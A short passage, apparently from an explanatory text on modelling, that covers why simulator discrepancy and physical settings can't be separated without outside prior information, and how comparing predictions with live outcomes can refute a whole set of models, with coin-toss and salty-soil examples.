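The data may also fail to separate the discrepancy from the settings. The line $2x - 1$ with a discrepancy of $(x-1)^2$ fits the curve exactly as well as the best line with its own discrepancy. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that to recover a simulator's physical settings, a modeller needs realistic prior information about the discrepancy as well as a term for it. That information has to come from outside the set, for example from someone who knows which physical process the simulator omits.

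### Comparing predictions with live outcomes

Once a system is in use, comparing its predictions with what happens can refute the whole set without a rival model. If every member gives a coin a 0.6 probability of heads, 1,000 tosses should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5. A result of 500 is more than six standard deviations too low, so all the members are almost certainly wrong. But this only works when the outcomes depend on what the models get wrong. However many plants are grown without salt, the results will match the set's predictions and won't reveal its error about salty soil. If the first outcome that reveals an error is an accident, engineers learn of the error too late to prevent that accident.
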